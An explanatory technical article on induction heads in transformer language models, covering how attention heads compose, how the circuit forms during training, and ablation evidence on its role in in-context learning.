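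- In *Q-composition*, the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries.
- In *K-composition*, it affects the later head's keys.
- In *V-composition*, it affects the later head's values, and so the information that the later head moves.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. To see how, let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$, and let $a_i$ be the sum of everything the first-layer heads wrote there. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, the score of a second-layer head, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, splits into four terms:

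$$(e_i + a_i)^T W_{QK} (e_j + a_j) = \underbrace{e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{tokens only}} + \underbrace{a_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{e_i^T W_{QK}\, a_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{a_i^T W_{QK}\, a_j}_{\text{both}}$$

A one-layer model has only the first term. The other three terms let the score depend on tokens other than those at positions $i$ and $j$.

V-composition does not change the attention patterns. Two heads linked this way behave like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a *virtual attention head*. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers can bring information from two tokens back. In an exercise that accompanies the paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, readers construct such a pair by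 hand, using only an eighth of the heads' capacity for the virtual head and leaving the rest for their individual functions.

### Measuring composition, and a software bug

To find out which heads in their two-layer model were composed, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrix through which a later head reads by the matrix through which an earlier head writes. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later one ignores, the product is zero. For K-composition between a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, the measure is

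$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ takes its place, and for V-composition, $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ does. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes.

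In the published figure, the only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which mainly attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads.

The figure was wrong because of a bug in the team's software. To save time, the code multiplied the matrices in a different order, which preserves the product's eigenvalues but not its norm. As a result, the code accidentally measured how much an induction head's query uses the directions that the first-layer head writes to. An induction circuit needs this link, so the faulty measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

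In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. In the discussion under *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, Olah acknowledged that the bug had led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in this model, which they had chosen because it seemed the simplest example of composition they could find.

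V-composition looked unimportant for each pair of heads, but many small effects might add up. Elhage and colleagues checked this by running the model several times with every head's attention pattern fixed to its normal values. In the first run, they saved each head's output but kept it out of the residual stream, leaving only the path that bypasses the heads. In the next run, they put the saved outputs into the stream, which added the paths through a single head. A third run added the paths through two heads, which reduced the loss only slightly. Since the fixed patterns already included the effects of Q- and K-composition, this result is evidence only against the importance of V-composition.

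### The circuit, step by step

In the sequence X Q K X, the circuit has to raise the logit of Q at the final X. It does this with one head in each layer.

In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it. At the position of Q, it attends to X and writes information about X into the residual stream, in directions separate from those that represent Q, so the stream at that position now encodes both the current token and the one before it.

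In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final X and compares it with the key at each position. The keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at Q represents "preceded by X" and matches the query. If this match gives a score of 6 and the other positions score 0, softmax produces these weights:

| Position | Token | Information in the key | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Attention weight |
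|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Nothing precedes it | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Q | Preceded by X | 6 | 403.4 | 0.993 |
| 3 | K | Preceded by Q | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | X | Preceded by K | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

The induction head then copies the token it attends to. Its value at position 2 comes from the token Q, not from the information about X, and its OV circuit raises the logit of Q. If the value came from the same directions as the key, the head would predict X instead.

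A score of 6 is enough to give Q a weight of 0.99 here because there are only three other positions. With 1,000 other positions at a score of 0, the weight on Q would fall to 0.29, and Q would need a score of about 11.5 to bring it back to 0.99. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads in the two-layer model use the start token as an attention sink.

A one-layer copying head relies on what it learned in training about which tokens can follow which. An induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text. This allows more confident predictions and works for unfamiliar names. The first paragraph of the first *Harry Potter* book contains the name "Dursley" several times, split into "D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "urs", an induction head can attend to the earlier "ley" and raise the logit for "ley".

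The K-composition term in the score describes the matching step exactly. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the token before, its output at position $j$ is $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$, and the term becomes

$$e_i^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

So the score at position $j$ depends on the token at $j-1$. Elhage and colleagues write the same term as

$$\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$$

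The first factor, the identity, means that the query uses the current token where it stands. The second factor is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which shifts the tokens on the key side by one place. The third, $W$, is a table of scores for every pair of tokens:

$$W = W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Here $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings. If $W$ gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the term raises attention to any position whose preceding token matches the current token.

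### Two tests of the mechanism

In the first test, on repeated random tokens, the heads attended to the right positions. Such text is very different from ordinary training data, so this is strong evidence that the heads respond to repetition itself. A head that always attended the same distance back could also pass if the repeat length were fixed, but it would fail on the *Harry Potter* paragraph, where the distances vary and the induction heads still find earlier copies.

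The second test used the weights alone. The proposed mechanism needs a QK circuit that matches identical tokens and an OV circuit that copies tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested for both with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a table is a mixture of tokens that the table turns into the same mixture multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that attending to this mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. For instance, a set of plural words might raise one another's logits. In the QK table $W$, positive eigenvalues indicate that tokens match themselves. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a large excess of positive ones is unlikely to be chance.

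Positive eigenvalues do not prove that every token copies itself, as this invented OV table shows:

| | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "cat" | −1 | −2 |
| Change in the logit of "dog" | +4 | +5 |

This table's eigenvalues are 1 and 3, yet attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat". A table's eigenvalues always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here −1 + 5 = 4, so positive eigenvalues mean only that attending to a token raises that token's own logit on average. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof, and found that they agreed with manual inspection of the tables.

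In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this result was circular, since they had selected these heads for their large K-composition and then examined the K-composition term. They answered that a large term need not be positive, and that the selection did not require the OV circuits to be positive.

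This answer is still valid despite the bug. A matrix and its negative have the same norm, so selecting heads by a norm cannot favour positive eigenvalues over negative ones. The faulty measure was, however, closer to the eigenvalue test than intended, since it already depended on the overlap between the query and the previous-token head's output.

### How much the simple circuit explains

The two tests show that the induction heads can match and copy, but not how much of the model's performance comes from this simple circuit. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* measured that in another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing feeds information from an unrelated text into every path that should be unimportant under a proposed explanation. If the explanation is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

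The experimenters looked at tokens after which induction tends to be useful. Feeding an unrelated text to the two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this 0.053 increase each explanation could undo. In the simplest explanation, the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and the keys depend only on the previous-token head's copy of the token before. The table gives the percentage of the loss recovered when the experimenters restricted each input alone and all three together.

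| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also using the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also allowing for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first refinement allows for first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and predictably change its representation. The second allows matches on several tokens, so a match on the pair "D", "urs" can carry more weight than a match on "urs" alone. The last concerns three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Each copy has the same embedding, so these heads write nearly what they would if they attended only to the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token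 head intact raised recovery to 91%, but that explanation is less specific about what the heads do.

The simple circuit accounts for only about a third of what the induction heads contribute in this model. The largest gap is in the queries, which use much more than the current token. Olah replied that the paper had presented K-composition with one previous-token head as the minimal way to build an induction head, and had also shown richer matching. He thinks the new results refine the account of what these heads match, rather than show them doing unrelated things. The refined explanations support this view, since all of them keep the basic steps of matching and copying.

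### Other ways to build the circuit

Some transformers can do induction by passing positions, rather than token identities, between tokens. In the sequence X Q K X, a first-layer head at the final X attends to the earlier X and copies its position, 1, to the final X. A second-layer head then uses that position in its query, adds one, and attends to position 2, which holds Q. This is Q-composition, because the first head's output affects the second head's query. The exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread call this method pointer arithmetic. If a model represents positions as sine and cosine waves, it can add one to a position by rotating pairs of numbers by a fixed angle.

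The method needs position information in the residual stream so that the first head's values can carry it. This rules it out for the models of Elhage and colleagues, which add position only to the inputs of queries and keys, and for models with rotary attention, a popular technique that also keeps position out of the stream. A model might still compute positions itself and store them in the stream, but *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the circuit, reports no known evidence that any model builds induction heads this way.

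Later experiments found the version of the circuit with a previous-token head in other small models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used a model with one head in each of its two layers, and found that MLPs were neither necessary nor useful for its task. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) used nine heads per layer. When the loss dropped during training, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads.

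MLP layers can change how the two attention layers connect. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced the circuit that a two-layer model with MLPs used to predict the next state in a sequence from earlier transitions. The first attention layer still attended to the previous state, and the second to positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. But the first MLP layer combined each state with the one before it, and the second attention layer took both its queries and keys from that MLP's output. Measuring only direct K-composition between the two attention layers would miss this connection.

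## When induction heads form during training

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in a trained two-layer model, but studying a trained model doesn't reveal when the heads appeared or what else changed at the time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training to find out. Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads supply most of the in-context learning in both large and small models.

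Their small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. They trained each on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of it. Their larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but they had only about 15 snapshots of each, mostly at intervals that doubled every time. Across the study, they ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times.

### Two measures

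In-context learning should make later tokens easier to predict than earlier ones, because the model has more text to draw on. Olsson and colleagues measured this with the *in-context learning score*, the drop in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text:

$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. These two positions were chosen somewhat arbitrarily, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

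The *prefix-matching score* measures how closely the attention of a single head resembles that of an induction head. Researchers generate $n$ random tokens, repeat them, and average the attention that the head pays from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it last time:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

With $n = 50$, the first term is the attention from position 51, which repeats the first token, to position 2. A head that always put all its attention in the right place would score 1.

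An induction head must also copy the token it attends to. In some of their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but lowered the attended token's logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, reports worse results with a measure of prefix matching alone than with one that includes the head's output.

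### A sudden change early in training

In models with at least two layers, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats at first. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (nearer 1 to 3 billion in the small models), it rose to about 0.4, and it hardly changed afterwards. In the large models, this rise came perhaps 1% or 2% of the way through training.

Induction heads appeared in the same window, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. The training loss also showed a small bump, where it fell more steeply than before or after. Since the loss averages over many thousands of tokens, a visible bump suggests a widespread change in the model's predictions. One-layer models formed no induction heads, gained little in-context learning and had no bump.

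Olsson and colleagues call this window the *phase change*. To see how it changed individual predictions, they compared models before and after it on the opening of *Harry Potter*. The models became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and induction heads would predict it again.

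After the phase change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only measures improvement after the 50th. The score is therefore a poor way to rank models by how well they use context.

### Testing the connection

Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons for caution about this evidence. With only 15 snapshots of a model, two changes can look simultaneous when they aren't. The models might also be learning to compose layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at the same time. Finally, the mechanism behind the score may change after the phase change even though the score stays constant. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and a further drop of 0.4 nats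 is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point, so other mechanisms may contribute later.

They also found no change in the training settings that could explain the timing. In the small models, however, the learning rate was rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change. Small models trained only on books went through the same phase change.

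For a stronger test, they altered the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In these *smeared-key* models, each head can blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a separate number $\alpha$ for each head, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, each position takes on the preceding token's key but keeps its own value vector. The head can therefore do induction without a previous-token head.

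One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change and developed in-context learning, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed how easily induction heads could form and kept the rest of the training the same. The one-layer result also counts against the explanation based on general composition, since a one-layer model has no second layer to compose with. But the researchers tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

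The ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that the model can predict only from context.

Olsson and colleagues considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, because removing a head can also disrupt the MLPs that use its output. In one six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on the score, and they could not explain why.

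Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a trained model shows only that the trained model needs the head, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key experiment comes closer to showing that it did, at least for very small models.

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, $N$, and the compute needed for each ablation grows with $N$, so the compute needed to test every head grows roughly as $N^{4/3}$. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10,000 times as much. Their argument that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in large models therefore rests mainly on correlation and on analogy with small models.

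### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the abrupt formation of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each input contained two handwritten characters with their labels, then one of the characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. The researchers assigned labels at random for every input, so the network could not memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the input and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

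Singh and colleagues illustrate how such a jump can arise with a toy problem. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has to find three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose products match those of the target lists $a^*$, $b^*$ and $c^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i\, b^*_j\, c^*_k - a_i\, b_j\, c_k\right)^2$$

Suppose each list holds a single number and each target is 1. The push on $a$ is then $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If $a$ is 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. Three parts that must be learned together therefore hardly improve for a long time and then speed each other up, while one part learned alone improves smoothly from the start.

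To find the corresponding parts of an induction circuit, they supplied some of the correct computation throughout training and let the network learn the rest. They call this *clamping*. In these experiments the second layer had only one active head.

| Supplied by the researchers | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
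| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

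Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to form together: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on the first two and mostly assumed that copying was easy. Using more kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, and using more labels slowed the copying but not the matching, but either change delayed the whole circuit. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

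The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and many of them became induction heads. Accuracy was still about 98% when the researchers removed the strongest one, and also when they kept only that one. Ablating heads one at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can therefore make each head look less important than it is. The network could also learn the task with a single second-layer head, but it took longer.

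### What determines the timing

Two papers from November 2025 address when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the answer for a simplified two-layer transformer. The input is $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to give that item's label. All weights start at zero, and each training step uses the average over all possible inputs. The data have no preferred direction, so rotating all the item vectors, for example, leaves their distribution unchanged.

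Under these assumptions, the paper proves that training can move the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, however many parameters the model has. In experiments, only three of the 19 coordinates became large. The first, $\alpha$, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, $\beta$, makes the final item attend to the matching item's label, and the third, $\gamma$, makes the model output that label. These correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found. A model that could learn only these three numbers formed the circuit slightly faster.

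The paper then calculates when each number first exceeds ½. For this step it assumes that only these three numbers change, that all items and labels are at right angles to one another, and that the answer is always in the last pair. The times are

$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha, \qquad T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means that, for large $N$, the time grows in proportion to $N^2$. Twice as many pairs therefore take about four times as long.

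The order follows from what an untrained model can do. Its attention is spread evenly, so each head returns an average of the whole context. About one part in $N$ of this average is the correct label, and outputting it is better than outputting nothing, so $\gamma$ grows first. The average that the first layer writes at each label also contains a faint trace of the item before it. The second layer can learn to match on this trace, but the signal is weaker by another factor of $N$, so it learns this later. Once matching and output work, attending to the right item in the first layer reduces the loss much more, so in this setting $\alpha$, which controls the previous-token step, soon grows too, last of the three.

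Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the timing in models trained on ordinary text. They used 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, including six from Pythia, a family of open models with many saved training snapshots. For each model, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the start of induction. If each update of the weights uses $B$ texts of $C$ tokens, the number of updates before this point is

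$$U = e^{13.26}\, B^{-0.37}\, C^{-0.62}$$

Multiplying by the $BC$ tokens in each update gives the number of training tokens:

$$N_{\text{tokens}} = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. Adding the number of parameters to the formula made no significant difference, so the larger models in this range formed induction heads no sooner than the smaller ones.

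According to the formula, doubling the context length means induction heads form after 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens. In the theoretical paper, a longer context always delays induction, but there the model learns only from its answer at the end of each input, so a longer input adds wrong labels to choose from without adding predictions to learn from. In ordinary text, the model learns from its prediction at every token, and longer texts contain more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for why another study, which used a recall task, found that longer contexts delayed induction heads.

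The formula may not apply to other training setups. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 120 texts of 8,192 tokens per update. For this setup, the formula predicts the change after about 0.4 billion tokens, but they observed it between 1 and 3 billion. Their texts were four times as long as any used to fit the formula. They also raised the learning rate slowly, and the formula does not include the learning rate.

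Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues generated texts, varying how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of all tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. They never formed when it followed only 10% of the time, however common recurrences were. They also did not form in models trained on ordinary text split into pieces of 16 tokens or fewer.

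A model that starts with the induction circuit learns faster for a while. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) studied pre-pretraining, a short round of training before the main one. After 10 million words of main training, the pre-pretrained model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 45% lower than that of a model that started from random weights. Transplanting only the induction circuit into a random model gave about 80% of the benefit of pre-pretraining at 30 million words. After 300 million words, pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by only 1%, because by then a model would have learned the circuit from the data anyway.

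### Induction heads that fade or change

Induction can also disappear after it forms. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to the task with handwritten characters, but this time each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either read the answer from the context or memorize the labels. To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. A network that relies on the context gives the swapped label rather than the one it memorized in training.

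At first the network followed the context. Between about 3 and 20 million training inputs, it used both context and memory, and after that it relied mainly on memory. However, this memory worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, because the second-layer heads had learned to attend to that label, whichever character it was next to, and copy it.

The second layer hardly changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier snapshots, each snapshot behaved as it had before, except those from the very beginning of training. The change was in the first layer, where the previous-token heads began attending to the current token instead. The same second-layer head can therefore do induction or something else, depending on the first layer's output.

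The two strategies also help each other. With labels that changed from input to input, so that only induction could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to memory. They reproduce the rise and fall of induction with an extended version of the toy problem:

$$\mathcal{L} = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \lambda\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

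$E_1$ is the error of the induction strategy, which needs parts $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $E_2$ is the error of the memory strategy, which needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. Learning the shared parts $b$ and $c$ helps both. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ together, because they compete for the first layer. Induction forms first because $d$ is larger and slower to learn. But as long as $\mu$ is above zero, only the memory strategy can reach the minimum loss, so it eventually replaces induction.

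If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy should last. Singh and colleagues tried to produce this case in the real network by making induction easier. They put the exact drawing that the network had to label in the context, instead of a different drawing of the same character. Induction then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

Language models show a milder version of this change. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) followed heads through eight snapshots of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. *Function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that declined as they took on their new role, but no head changed in the other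 direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Or these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because they split their attention between the two. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance on tasks taught by example, which is evidence against the second explanation. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and nobody has yet tested it by removing induction heads during training.

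Other heads in these models remained induction heads. As a group, the strongest induction heads levelled off or weakened only slightly after their early rise. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gained layers during training or ran the same layers more than once, and found that the fully trained models still use induction heads. In two of them, removing induction heads eventually harmed predictions late in a 4,096-token text more than removing function-vector heads did.

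## Do induction heads drive in-context learning in large models?

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads also supply most of the in-context learning in large models, but they had strong evidence from ablations only for small attention-only models. They suggested that an induction head in a large model can not only continue A B … A with B, but also follow a looser rule, A* B* … A → B, where A* only resembles A and B* only resembles B. For example, A and A* could be the same word in two languages. Such heads could help with translation, classification and other tasks that involve no literal repetition.

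### Heads that match inexactly

To show that this was plausible, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They gave each head a prefix-matching score and a copying score. The copying score measures whether the head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.89 | 0.75 |
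| Translation head | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern-matching head | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Given the same text in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, even when the languages differ in word order. It does not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

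One test of the pattern-matching head used lines of made-up text, each consisting of two words, a colon and a number that depended on the kinds of words. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions.

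Olsson and colleagues hand-picked these heads and did not ablate them. The examples show that one head can do both literal and inexact matching, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two things. One is the fall in a model's loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, which the in-context learning score measures. The other is *few-shot learning*, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model answers "late".

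Olsson and colleagues chose the first meaning because it is more general, but acknowledged that it does not isolate particular abilities. A model can lower its loss far into a text by predicting repeated names and phrases, which is what induction heads do best. But no head can copy the answer "late" from the example prompt, because it doesn't appear there. In other few-shot tasks, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, the right answer usually appears among the examples, so copying can help.

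### Ablating induction heads in few-shot tasks

The best direct evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot learning comes from Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They ranked the attention heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads) by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% in each model. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

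Their first tasks used arbitrary labels, so the models could not rely on the labels' usual meanings. In one task, four letters in the pattern "X H X H" get the label "Foo" and four random letters get "Bar". In another, the label depends on the kinds of words in a pair, such as a fruit and an animal. With ten examples of the repeated-letter task, Llama was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads, about ten heads, lowered this to 59.7%, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 85.9%. The table gives Llama's accuracy when they intervened on 3% of the heads.

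| Task | Examples in prompt | Full model | Induction heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 10 | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Nested letters, such as X B V B X | 10 | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |

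For the blocking column, Crosbie and Shutova kept the induction heads but stopped each token in them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. In most of these tasks, this did nearly as much damage as ablating the heads, and in InternLM2 it usually did more. One possible reason for the greater damage is that a blocked head must attend somewhere else, and may then write misleading information to the residual stream.

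They also measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks. When Llama judged whether a sentence was subjective, ablating 1% of the induction heads removed 63.8% of this improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, the ablated model did worse with ten examples than with none. But on hate speech detection, ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random ones.

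*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a version of Llama 2 that also processes speech. Given examples in its prompt, the model learned to read sentences aloud. Zero-ablating the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced this ability, while zero-ablating 50 random heads had little effect.

Both experiments compare attention heads only with other attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, July 2026) added a comparison with MLP layers in eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, a task for which induction heads should be especially useful. Zero-ablating the strongest induction head did significantly more harm than ablating random heads in only three of the eight models. Ablating the whole MLP at the same layer did about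 as much harm as ablating the induction head, or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, ablating the MLP lowered the in-context learning measure by 2.16, while ablating the head lowered it by 1.41.

This is weak evidence against induction heads. Removing only one of them may understate their importance, as it did in the network that Singh and colleagues trained, and an MLP layer is much larger than a single head. But the result shows that a large drop after an ablation is not enough to identify the main mechanism. Crosbie and Shutova note that their experiments could not rule out other mechanisms.

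### How researchers find function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2023) gives the main rival explanation of few-shot learning. A *function vector* represents the task shown by a prompt's examples. Adding the vector for antonyms to the residual stream can make a model produce antonyms even when its prompt contains no examples of them.

To find the heads that produce these vectors, researchers use a form of activation patching:

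1. They run the model on many correct prompts for a task $t$, each with several examples, and average the output of each head $h$ at the last position. Call this average $\bar{h}_t$.
2. They shuffle the answers in the prompts. "Hot: cold, tall: short, early:" might become "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", which no longer demonstrates the task.
3. They run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises.

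The head's score for one prompt is therefore

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = P\left(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\, h := \bar{h}_t\right) - P\left(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\right)$$

Heads with a high average score over many prompts and tasks are function-vector heads. The sum of their average outputs for one task is its function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top heads}} \bar{h}_t$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues found that the highest-scoring heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would on such prompts. But several of the high-scoring heads did not attend like induction heads on repeated random tokens, the usual test for induction heads.

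This makes the blocking experiment harder to interpret. Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention to the labels in the examples, and a function-vector head may need to attend to those same labels.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score, about 20 heads in the largest models. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. However, the typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads, and in most models the typical induction head had a similarly high function-vector score.

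This correlation can confound an ablation experiment. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes some strong function-vector heads, whose effect can then be mistaken for an effect of induction. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by leaving the top 2% of one type of head intact when they ablated the other.

They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. Without the control, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With the control, most of this effect disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. The difference between induction heads and function-vector heads was larger in larger models,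 and in the smallest model both mattered about equally.

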